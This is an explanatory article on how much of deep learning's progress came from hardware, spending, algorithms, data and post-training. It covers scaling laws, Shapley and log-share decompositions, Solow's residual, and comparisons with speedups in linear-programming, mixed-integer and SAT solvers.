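# How much of deep learning's progress came from hardware, algorithms, data and post-training

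## What is being divided: compute, algorithms, data and post-training

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It became the standard approach to image recognition after 2012, when AlexNet, a network from the University of Toronto, set the record on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It then spread to speech, games, biology and above all language, where it underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT. The systems have become far better and far bigger over that time. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, training AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. Training the language model GPT-3 in 2020 took 3.1 × 10²³, about 660,000 times as many.

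As computing power grew, researchers also redesigned the networks, found better ways to train them, cleaned up the text they learn from and added new stages of training. Because these changes happened at the same time, their contributions are hard to separate, and estimates differ. The answer matters for forecasts. If progress came mostly from buying more chips, it should slow when money or electricity runs short, but if it came mostly from ideas, AI systems that do research might speed it up without any new chips.

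### Training and scoring a model

A neural network is a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the network makes a prediction about an example, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. A language model trains on stretches of text, which software first cuts into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model predicts the next token.

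A model's error is measured by its loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used cross-entropy loss, which is still the usual choice. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. A loss of 2 means that the model is about as unsure as someone guessing among seven equally likely tokens (e² ≈ 7.4). The loss doesn't directly show whether a model can fix a bug or pass an exam, so developers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks.

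The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples, using tens of thousands of chips or more for weeks or months, to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine that model, for instance by training it on examples of good answers or by using reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program verifies as correct, such as the solution to a maths problem. Post-training can make a model much better at maths without making it any better at predicting web text, so studies that rely on loss mostly cover pretraining.

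### Where more compute comes from

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that went into a model, whatever they cost and however fast they ran. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, in a guide to estimating it, break it into four factors:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × training time

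Peak speed is the most FLOP per second that a chip can do, and utilization is the fraction of that peak that a training run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, puts utilization at 30 to 50 percent for large runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or the network. It uses ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, as an example. The developers reported using the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip for about 2,500 days. Multiplying that by 86,400 seconds per day, a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilization of 0.3 gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

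Each factor can grow on its own. Epoch AI estimates that among the largest training runs since 2018, chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold, while total training compute grew about 4.2-fold. Utilization may have risen 1.1-fold a year, but that figure is based on only 22 models. Only the growth in chip speed reflects better chips. More chips and longer runs cost more money, and runs cannot keep getting longer forever. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that the longest runs will reach that limit around 2027 if current trends continue.

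Growth in training compute can also be divided into higher spending and more compute per dollar. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for the leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 and the cost of training 3.5-fold, so compute per dollar has grown about 1.4-fold a year. That is close to the 1.49-fold yearly rise since 2023 in chip price-performance, the peak FLOP per second that a dollar of hardware buys, although the periods differ. By this accounting, most of the growth in compute came from bigger budgets. Price-performance is different from chip speed, since a chip that is twice as fast at twice the price doubles the speed but leaves price-performance unchanged. Progress that a study attributes to "compute" may therefore come from better hardware, larger budgets, longer runs or some mixture of them.

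### The scaling law

Extra compute lowers loss in a fairly regular way. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at the AI lab DeepMind, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to the results:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/Nᵃ is the penalty for a network of limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the penalty for a limited amount of training text. A, B, a and b are constants that come out of the fit. A second formula ties the two quantities to the budget:

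C = 6ND

C is training compute in FLOP, and 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open model for code, attributes these to two calculations in each layer, one for its weights and one for its inputs. The formula omits some work that grows with the length of the text, but this is a small part of the total unless the text is very long for the size of the network.

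Two of DeepMind's models make a good example. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and so used roughly the same compute. With constants that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted to the DeepMind data (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478, b = 0.3658), the formula gives these losses:

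| Model | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

Gopher was too big for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla beat it on a wide range of benchmarks without requiring a new chip or a new kind of network.

The difference looks tiny, as differences in loss always do at this level. Under the same constants, and with the best split between parameters and tokens, ten times the compute removes only about a third of the loss above E, which for Chinchilla would be a drop from about 1.97 to 1.92.

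Most studies that divide up progress in language models use this formula or a variant of it, so its weaknesses matter. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the constants because the published ones were wrong. DeepMind's fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding added to the error. The published constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the refit gives about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla. Extrapolation is a bigger worry. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to DeepMind's smaller runs and tested it on runs with up to 50 times the compute. The formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

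The ratio of 20 is also only a rule for minimizing loss on a fixed training compute budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often train a small model on far more text than that, because a smaller model takes less compute to run afterwards. Judging such a model by training compute alone understates the efficiency of the methods used to build it.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

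A change of 0.03 in loss means little to most people, and a few points on one benchmark are hard to compare with a few points on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common measure called the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase for the old method to match the new method's result.

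Suppose the old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some loss and the new one needs 5 × 10²³. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calls this halving a compute-equivalent gain of 2. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain. A lab that uses the full 10²⁴ FLOP on the new method has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is what the old method would need to get the same result. Adding another improvement with a gain of 3 raises the effective compute to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, provided that neither improvement reduces the other's gain.

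This arithmetic also holds only if a method gives the same gain in small and large runs, and often it doesn't. Ho and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla's way of splitting a compute budget between parameters and tokens cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 4, depending on the size of the model. The gains from some other changes depend much more strongly on scale.

### The categories

Seven kinds of change come up again and again in the literature.

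| Category | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips do more FLOP per second or per dollar | Nvidia's Blackwell chips replacing the previous generation |
| Spending | Developers pay for more chips or longer runs | A cluster with twice as many chips |
| Systems efficiency | The same calculation takes less time or money | FlashAttention, which gets the same result with less traffic to and from memory |
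| Architecture | The design of the network | The transformer, which can draw on all earlier tokens at once, replacing the LSTM, which reads them one by one |
| Optimizer and training recipe | The rule that adjusts the weights, and the settings around it | Adam, an optimizer that sets the size of each step separately for every weight |
| Data | The quality and mix of the training text | Removing junk and duplicate pages from a web crawl |
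| Post-training | Training after pretraining | Reinforcement learning on maths problems with checkable answers |

Hardware, spending and systems efficiency determine how many FLOP a lab can get, and the other four factors determine what it gets out of each one. FlashAttention is hard to classify. Ho and colleagues list it among the algorithmic innovations in language modelling, but they estimate progress from parameters and tokens, and FlashAttention changes neither because it does the same calculation faster.

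"Data" in the table means better text, since the amount of text is already counted in training compute (C = 6ND). Ho and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish better data from algorithms that use the same data better, and many papers count both as "algorithmic progress". In an essay, Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" for anything that reduces the training compute needed for a given result, whether from algorithms or data.

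Some changes fit more than one category, however the categories are defined. Low-precision arithmetic stores each number in, say, 16 bits instead of 32, which lets a chip do more operations per second. It works only if the chip has circuits for it and the training software can cope with the rounding. Epoch AI's database counts a 16-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, so it attributes the whole speedup to peak speed and none of it to software. For MedBERT, a medical model whose developers did not report details of its arithmetic, Epoch AI notes that those details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

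Data filtering also makes it hard to separate data from algorithms and compute. A developer may train a small model to grade web pages and then keep only the pages with high grades. This improves the data, but the filter is a product of algorithms and compute, and a count of the FLOP used to train the final model leaves that compute out.

Researchers also need to separate efficiency gains, which reach an already attainable result with fewer resources, from capability gains, which reach a result the older method would not reach at any realistic amount of compute. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, mostly improves efficiency. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of the language model BERT for about 3 percent of its training compute. But somebody had to train BERT first, and a lab cannot surpass its best teacher model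 through distillation alone. A better architecture can bring both kinds of gain, since the lab can either save the compute or use it to get better results than before. If the old method levels off short of the new result, no amount of extra compute will get it there, so the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value. This problem arises with some post-training gains.

### The competing answers

Researchers disagree about how much each category contributed, partly because they calculate shares in different ways, such as Shapley values and log shares. Earlier work reviewed by Ho and colleagues found that algorithms contributed about as much as compute to progress in image recognition. For language models, Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 percent of the gains to scaling up compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study led by Hans Gundlach, traces most of the algorithmic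 gain to a few changes that help more as training runs get larger. Beren Millidge, whose argument is presented in Epoch AI's essay, holds that most of the improvement came from better data. Bengio and colleagues find that since the start of 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

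## Why a factor's share depends on how it is calculated

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by a compute-equivalent gain, and a product has no natural division into shares. Asking how much of it came from compute is like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Researchers still calculate shares in several ways, and compute's share can range from under a quarter to over nine-tenths on the same facts.

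If a lab's training compute grows 10-fold while better algorithms bring a compute-equivalent gain of 4, effective compute that starts at 1 ends at 40, a gain of 39. Compute's share of that gain depends on which change is counted first. If compute is counted first, it raises effective compute from 1 to 10, a gain of 9, so its share is 9/39, or 23 percent. If algorithms are counted first, they raise effective compute from 1 to 4, and the extra compute then raises it from 4 to 40, a gain of 36, so compute's share is 36/39, or 92 percent.

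The two answers differ because of an interaction term. Compute alone would have brought a gain of 9 and algorithms alone a gain of 3, for a total of 12. The other 27 (9 × 3) appears only when the lab has both, and the calculation credits all of it to whichever factor is added last. Looking up which change came first doesn't help much, because labs made both at the same time.

Here are the main ways of doing the sum for this lab:

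| Calculation | Compute | Algorithms | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 23% | 77% | How far would the extra compute have taken the old algorithms? |
| Algorithms first | 92% | 8% | How far would the new algorithms have gone on the old compute? |
| Remove each factor separately | 92% | 77% | How much of the gain would disappear without this factor? |
| Shapley value | 58% | 42% | How much does this factor add on average, if every order is equally likely? |
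| Log share | 62% | 38% | What fraction of the doublings in effective compute came from this factor? |

The middle row adds up to 169 percent because it counts the interaction between compute and algorithms twice. Without the extra compute, the lab would have ended at 4 instead of 40, losing 36 of its gain of 39. Without the new algorithms, it would have ended at 10 and lost 30. Losing either factor also loses the interaction, so the claim that most of the progress would not have happened without more chips is no evidence against the same claim about better algorithms. These figures are useful for estimating how much progress a chip shortage would have prevented, but they can't be used as shares of credit.

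### The Shapley value

In the early 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes a player's share as their "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Economists later applied the rule to causes instead of players, as *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (Shorrocks, 2013) does for inequality.

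Let v(S) be the outcome when only the factors in the set S have changed and all others are still at their starting values. With n factors in total, the contribution of factor j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves j out, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The second bracket is what j adds to that set. The first is the chance that exactly those factors come before j in a random order. With two factors each order has a weight of one half, so compute gets (9 + 36)/2 = 22.5 of the 39, or 58 percent. This amounts to giving compute its own 9 plus half of the interaction.

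Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, give four properties that together single out this formula:

- The contributions add up to the whole gain.
- The order in which someone lists the factors makes no difference, and two factors with the same effects get the same credit.
- A factor that never changes the outcome gets nothing.
- If the outcome is a sum of several outcomes, each factor's contribution is the sum of its contributions to them.

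No other rule has all four properties. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) chose the method for this reason in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. Their model predicts a network's accuracy from its year, training data and compute. Changing these inputs one at a time gives different shares for each of the six possible orders, so they average over all six.

Averaging removes the arbitrary choice of order, but splitting the interaction equally is still a convention. An equal split makes sense for players who might each refuse to join the team, but the reason for applying it to a chip and an optimizer is less obvious.

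A factor's share also depends on how finely the analyst divides the factors. Suppose the lab's algorithmic gain of 4 came from a new architecture and a new optimizer, each with a gain of 2. If the analyst counts them as separate factors, each receives 23 percent, and compute's share falls from 58 to 54 percent, although nothing about the lab has changed. An extension of the method by the game theorist Guillermo Owen avoids this by treating a group of factors as one, but the analyst still has to choose the groups.

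### The outcome matters too

Researchers might want to explain outcomes other than effective compute, so the table below shows several for the same lab. The loss figures use the scaling law with the constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and here the loss starts at 4.

| Outcome | Compute's share if first | Compute's share if last | Shapley value |
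|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | 23% | 92% | 58% |
| Logarithm of effective compute | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Loss | 70% | 55% | 62% |
| Perplexity | 80% | 42% | 61% |
| A test question that needs an effective compute of 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A test question that needs an effective compute of 20 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

A factor gets a larger share of the gain in effective compute when it is added last, because it multiplies everything before it, but a larger share of the reduction in loss when it is added first, because returns diminish. The Shapley value averages over all the possible orders, which removes most of this effect, and it barely changes across the four smooth measures.

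When progress is measured by accuracy on a test, each factor's share depends on the test's questions. Extra compute alone brings this lab to an effective compute of 10, which is enough for the question that needs 8, while better algorithms alone bring it only to 4. Compute therefore gets all the credit for that question, whichever factor is added first. Neither factor alone is enough for the question that needs 20, so they split the credit equally. A benchmark's accuracy is an average over its questions, so by the fourth property compute's contribution to accuracy is the average of its contributions to each question. For this same lab, compute's share of the newly solved questions could be anywhere from 50 to 100 percent, depending on how many of them need an effective compute between 4 and 10.

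With real data, the choice of measure can matter less. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated their analysis using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, instead of accuracy. In their comparison of AlexNet with ViT-e, a far larger and later network, the share attributed to algorithms fell only from 41.6 to 40.2 percent.

The choice of method matters more when growth is very large. Ho and colleagues extrapolate that from 2014 to 2023 training compute grew about a million-fold and algorithms brought a gain of about 22,000-fold. A Shapley value calculated on raw effective compute would give each factor almost exactly 50 percent, because the interaction between them is far larger than either factor's separate effect. Any two very large gains would produce the same split, so it carries almost no information here. On a log scale, compute's share is 58 percent, which Ho and colleagues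 round up to "slightly under two-thirds". The same paper's range of 60 to 95 percent is a Shapley result for perplexity and covers several pairs of models instead of one trend.

### Log shares, and what breaks them

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which removes the interaction. In the example, log 40 = log 10 + log 4, so compute's share is log 10 / log 40, or 62 percent. Effective compute doubled about 5.3 times, with 3.3 doublings from compute and 2 from algorithms. These shares don't depend on the order in which the factors are counted. Compute's share also stays the same if the algorithms are split into an architecture and an optimizer, which get one doubling each.

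This works only if the new algorithms give the same gain at every budget. Suppose instead that the gain is

f(C) = kC^g

where C is the compute spent on the new method and k and g are constants. If g is zero the method is scale-invariant, and if g is positive the gain grows with the budget. Effective compute is C × f(C), so

log(effective compute) = log k + log C + g log C

The lab would have gained log C even with the old method, and log k is the part of the gain that didn't require more compute. The g log C term exists only because the lab both changed its method and bought more compute, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

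If C is measured in multiples of the starting budget, with k = 2 and g = 0.3, the new method multiplies effective compute by 2 at the old budget and by 2 × 10^0.3, or about 4, at ten times that budget. Effective compute again ends at about 40. In base-10 logarithms the total is 1.6, made up of 1.0 from compute, 0.3 from the method at its original scale and 0.3 from the two together. Compute's log share is 62 percent if the joint part is credited to algorithms and 81 percent if it is credited to compute. Adding compute first also gives 62 percent, and adding it last gives 81 percent, so the share again depends on the order.

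An exponent of 0.3 is realistic. In the experiments behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the loss above E fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for transformers. To keep pace with a transformer, an LSTM's compute would have to grow as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with an exponent g of about 0.39, which multiplies it by about 2.4 for each tenfold increase in compute. These figures come from small training runs and may not hold for large ones. Some gains also don't follow a power law. In the same paper's calculations, the benefit of Chinchilla's way of splitting a compute budget first shrinks and then grows as budgets rise.

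Two improvements may also partly fix the same weakness, in which case multiplying their separate gains overstates their combined effect.

### Solow's residual

Economists have lived with a version of this problem since the 1950s. In 1957 Robert Solow asked how much of the growth in American output came from more machines and more work, and how much from using them better. The method, growth accounting, can be written in a simple form as Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where Y is output, K capital, L labour and A everything else. In growth rates this becomes

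growth of Y = growth of A + α × growth of K + (1 − α) × growth of L

Statisticians estimate Y, K and L, and usually take α from capital's share of national income. Nobody measures A, so economists calculate its growth by subtraction and call the result Solow's residual. Solow found that this residual accounted for about seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour of work between 1909 and 1949.

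Calculating growth rates over small steps makes the interaction term negligible. If compute grows by 1 percent and algorithmic efficiency by 0.4 percent, effective compute grows by 1.404 percent, of which the interaction term is only 0.004 percentage points. Adding up many such steps gives the log shares. With a scale-dependent method, however, the sum depends on when the lab adopts the method as compute grows. In the example with g = 0.3, each 1 percent of extra compute adds about 1 percent to effective compute before the lab changes its method and 1.3 percent after. Compute's share is 81 percent if the lab switches at the start, 72 percent if it switches halfway (counting in doublings), and 62 percent if it switches at the end. The actual timeline gives one definite set of shares, but they describe only that timeline, since a lab that had switched earlier would have produced different shares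 with the same inventions.

A bigger difficulty is that the residual contains more than new technology. Solow's A also includes better management, workers moving from farms to factories, schooling (if labour is measured only in hours), improvements in machines that the capital figures miss, and errors in the data. Moses Abramovitz, who had calculated a similar residual a year earlier, called it a measure of our ignorance.

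"Algorithmic progress" in many studies of deep learning is a residual of the same kind. Ho and colleagues fit a scaling law in which a model's parameters and training data become more effective with every calendar year. The year does the work of Solow's A: it picks up anything that improved over time while parameters and data stayed fixed. Better data goes in, and so do several other things:

- **Longer contexts.** Newer models can draw on longer stretches of earlier text, which lowers their loss. Ho and colleagues estimate roughly that this effect could be 10 to 60 percent as large as the whole yearly gain from algorithms.
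- **Training text that resembles the test.** They cite a model whose perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles fell from 8.27 to 5.59 when its developers put Wikipedia and other high-quality text into a training set of fixed size.
- **Changes in tokens.** Switching from whole words to fragments of words cut one LSTM's perplexity by about 30 percent with no other change to the network.

Ho and colleagues don't think that inconsistent testing accounts for their result. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10 percent, and they doubt that testing procedures changed enough each year to produce a fall that large. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the residual is mostly noise, but the residual still doesn't measure algorithms alone.

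The shares also depend on how the calculation treats scale. Solow's growth accounting assumes constant returns, meaning that doubling both capital and labour doubles output. If large economies are more productive because they are large, the benefit of size is counted in the productivity term, A. Compute budgets in deep learning rose nearly every year, so a fit that assumes algorithms give the same gain at every scale counts the gain that grows with compute, g log C, as part of the yearly trend. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that the steady progress in earlier estimates may come from a few old inventions whose benefits grow with compute, rather than from a steady stream of new ones.

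Deep learning researchers can measure k and g instead of assuming them, by training an old network and a new one on the same text with several amounts of compute. Economists cannot run the equivalent experiment, which would mean repeating the twentieth century with half the machines.

### Shares with a stated baseline

The best defence of decomposition is that many of its users want to know how fast effective compute grew and how much of that growth would continue if one source stopped, and they don't need shares of credit for that. Log shares and growth rates are enough to work out both. If the lab in the first example had frozen its compute, and its algorithms gave the same gain at every scale, it would have had 2 doublings instead of 5.3. This calculation doesn't require dividing an interaction, and the result is the same whichever factor is counted first.

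A study's estimate is meaningful only if it states the method it compares against, the budget at which it measures the gain, the outcome and the period. These choices can completely change the result. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of transformers trained on growing budgets with a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Their compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary transformers.

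The figure of zero rests on the assumption that the gain from a mixture of experts is the same at every scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites later work in which that gain rises with compute. A positive growth rate would still differ from 63 percent, even though both describe the same models in the same years.

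A factor's share also depends on the level of performance used for the comparison. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the compute needed to reach 60 percent accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88 percent halved every 0.7 months. Old networks could reach 60 percent with a moderate amount of extra compute, but they might have needed an enormous amount to reach 88 percent, so almost any newer method looks like a huge saving at that level.

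Forethought also estimates algorithmic progress with compute held fixed. Using estimates from an earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, it puts the algorithmic gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold with compute growing as it actually did, but only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. The current version of the paper has lower totals, but the distinction still matters, and anyone forecasting a world without more chips needs the slower rate. Even that rate may be too optimistic for the future, since nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from a single change, the move from LSTMs to transformers.

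## Hardware and algorithm speedups in linear programming, SAT and other solvers

Researchers usually find that better algorithms contributed about as much as better hardware in older fields of computing. Most of the evidence comes from solvers, programs that find exact answers to precisely stated mathematical problems. A solver from 1990 still works, so researchers can time old and new code on the same machine, or the same code on old and new machines. They don't have to infer the two contributions from a trend over time.

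Linear programming (LP) maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum of quantities, subject to limits on other weighted sums of those quantities. It can be used, for example, to find a refinery's most profitable mix of products. Mixed-integer programming (MIP) also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of planes an airline flies. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of determining whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false.

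### Bixby's tests of CPLEX

Robert Bixby, a mathematician who helped found the companies behind the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, timed successive releases of both. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that between 1988 and 2004, linear programming sped up by a factor of about 3,300 from algorithms and 1,600 from machines, or about 5.3 million combined. Algorithms account for 52 percent of the doublings in speed (their log share).

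That near-even split depends on the period. In the mid-1980s, after nearly forty years of work, specialists believed that LP software could improve little further. The 3,300-fold improvement followed, but Bixby writes that the standard algorithms hardly improved after 2004. A study of only 2004 to 2012 would have attributed nearly all of the speedup to hardware.

For mixed-integer programming (MIP), Bixby ran twelve CPLEX releases from 1991 to 2007 on identical machines, using 1,892 real-world problems with a limit of 30,000 seconds each. He compared each release with the one before it and multiplied the average speedups, getting a total speedup of more than 29,000 times from software alone. A single release in 1998 contributed a factor of more than 10. In that release, CPLEX's developers implemented some thirty years of useful published theory that commercial solvers had mostly ignored.

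The total of 29,000 is less reliable than it looks. The researcher Andrea Lodi compared the first and last of these releases directly on 1,734 problems and found an average speedup of only 68. That comparison understates the gain, because it counts a problem that the old release would have needed years to solve as taking 30,000 seconds. Bixby's method leaves out, at each step, the problems that neither release could solve, so it multiplies averages taken over different sets of problems. It can therefore give a total of 29,000 even if no single problem became 29,000 times faster.

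*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that Bixby, as Gurobi's chief executive, had an incentive to show large gains, but it also considers the estimate conservative because of the time limit. In *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, Bixby (2017) adds later Gurobi releases and calculates a software speedup of 1.3 million times since 1991. He estimates that the new software on a 1991 machine would run about 300 times faster than the 1991 software on a new machine. Together, these figures imply a hardware gain of around 4,300 times and a log share of 63 percent for algorithms, but this estimate has the same problems as the multiplied averages.

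### Where the factor of 43,000 comes from

Discussions of algorithmic progress often cite a 43,000-fold gain from algorithms in fifteen years. The number spread through *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by PCAST, the council of scientists that advises the US president. The report credits the optimization expert Martin Grötschel with observing that a production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. It attributes a factor of roughly 1,000 of the speedup to processors and 43,000 to algorithms.

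The 82-year figure almost certainly comes from one of Bixby's tests, on a single LP with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. On the same 2-gigahertz Pentium 4, the 1988 version of CPLEX took 29.8 days and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times faster. The 82-year figure appears to be an extrapolation, since multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 to account for slower processors gives 82 years.

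The famous 43,000-fold speedup is for a single problem. Bixby's average for LP over almost the same period was 3,300, about a thirteenth as much. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, thinks Grötschel's example was very likely chosen for its large speedup. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, object that PCAST used progress in linear solvers to support a claim about "many areas" of computing. Even taken at face value, speedups of 43,000 from algorithms and 1,000 from hardware give algorithms 61 percent of the total on a log scale, which is much less lopsided than the raw ratio of 43 to 1.

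### Progress from 2001 to 2020

In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) ran solvers from around 2001 and 2020 on the same modern desktop computer. For each problem, they kept the fastest time from each generation of solvers. To measure the hardware speedup separately, they also ran old CPLEX code on both the modern computer and an 870-megahertz Pentium III.

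| Problems and period | Hardware | Algorithms | Total | Algorithms' log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP, 1988–2004 (Bixby) | 1,600× | 3,300× | 5.3 million× | 52% |
| LP, 2001–2020 (Koch and colleagues) | 20× | 9× | 180× | 42% |
| MIP, 2001–2020 (Koch and colleagues) | 20× | 50× | 1,000× | 57% |

The hardware factor of 20 is an average of speedups that ranged from about 7 to more than 45, depending on the problem and on whether the computer's other cores were busy. It was also measured with code that uses one core, whereas the new solvers could use eight. The algorithms column therefore includes any benefit from the extra cores, although that benefit belongs to the interaction term because it required both new chips and new code.

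Koch and colleagues didn't try to divide the 50-fold gain among individual inventions. Commercial developers keep some of their methods secret, and the methods also affect one another. One simplification of a problem can make another possible, and when researchers switch off one component, the others often partly compensate for its absence.

### Problems that the old solvers never finished

The averages include only problems that both generations solved within a day: 56 of the 60 LPs, but only 105 of the 339 MIPs. In the 2017 edition of MIPLIB, a standard collection of MIPs, no old solver could solve 149 of the 240 problems within 24 hours on the modern computer. The new solvers solved these in an average of 104 seconds (geometric mean).

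The speedup on such problems can't be measured, because nobody knows how long the old code would have taken, and sometimes it would never have finished. Bixby gives a small example, which amounts to finding whole numbers x and y, positive or negative, that make x + y as large as possible while 2x + 2y is at most 1. The classic method, branch and bound, first ignores the whole-number rule and finds a solution such as x = ½, y = 0. It then splits the problem into one case with x at most 0 and another with x at least 1, and repeats. In this example the fractions keep moving between x and y, so the search never ends, however fast the chip. A modern solver first divides the constraint by 2, which gives x + y at most ½. Since x + y must be a whole number, it is at most 0, and the problem is solved.

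Leaving these problems out understates algorithmic progress. Including them requires an assumption about the old solver's time, and the assumption can determine the result. Koch and colleagues show this with the same MIPLIB problems and the same software:

| Time assigned to an unsolved problem | "Speedup" with a 1-hour limit | "Speedup" with a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| The limit itself | 37× | 335× |
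| 10 times the limit | 226× | 1,647× |
| 100 times the limit | 1,374× | 8,125× |

They prefer to report the 50-fold speedup and the number of newly solvable problems separately, which seems right. Other biases exaggerate the speedup. Problems usually enter a collection because somebody found them hard, and developers tune their solvers to do well on MIPLIB.

The relative importance of hardware and algorithms also changes as a problem becomes easier to solve. According to Koch and colleagues, the first solution almost always comes from a better algorithm. Hardware and algorithms then both reduce the solving time until the problem is easy, after which only hardware helps. The old solvers took between 2 and 24 hours on only 14 problems, so a machine twelve times faster would, on its own, have brought only those 14 within a two-hour limit.

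More recent reviews describe continued progress without separating the contributions of hardware and algorithms. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined MIP speedup since the early 2000s at between a thousandfold and a millionfold. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists several new Chinese solvers, some of which are now among the leaders on standard benchmarks. Hardware and software may also have become harder to separate. In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics chips (GPUs), but researchers have since made increasingly effective use of them for LP.

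### A time leap for SAT solvers

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested three solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a Pentium III computer from 1999, and three from 1996 to 2003 on a server from 2019. Every solver got 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. They also ran the old solvers on the old computer and the new solvers on the new server, which completes the four combinations needed to calculate a Shapley value.

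| Problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers, average | 94 | 191 |
| Solved by at least one old solver | 87 | 124 |
| Solved by at least one new solver | 124 | 198 |

New solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, compared with 80 for old solvers on the new computer. The number of problems solved by at least one solver in the group was 124 for both combinations. By Shapley value, algorithms account for 55 percent of the gain in the average and exactly 50 percent of the gain in the combined count. About half of the gain in the average comes from the interaction between hardware and algorithms.

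Results for individual solvers vary far more than the averages. Among the old solvers, siege solved 37 problems on the old computer and 93 on the new one, while Grasp improved only from 73 to 76. MapleSat19, which won a major SAT competition in 2019, solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, where both of the other new solvers solved more. Fichte and colleagues have no firm explanation but suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern hardware.

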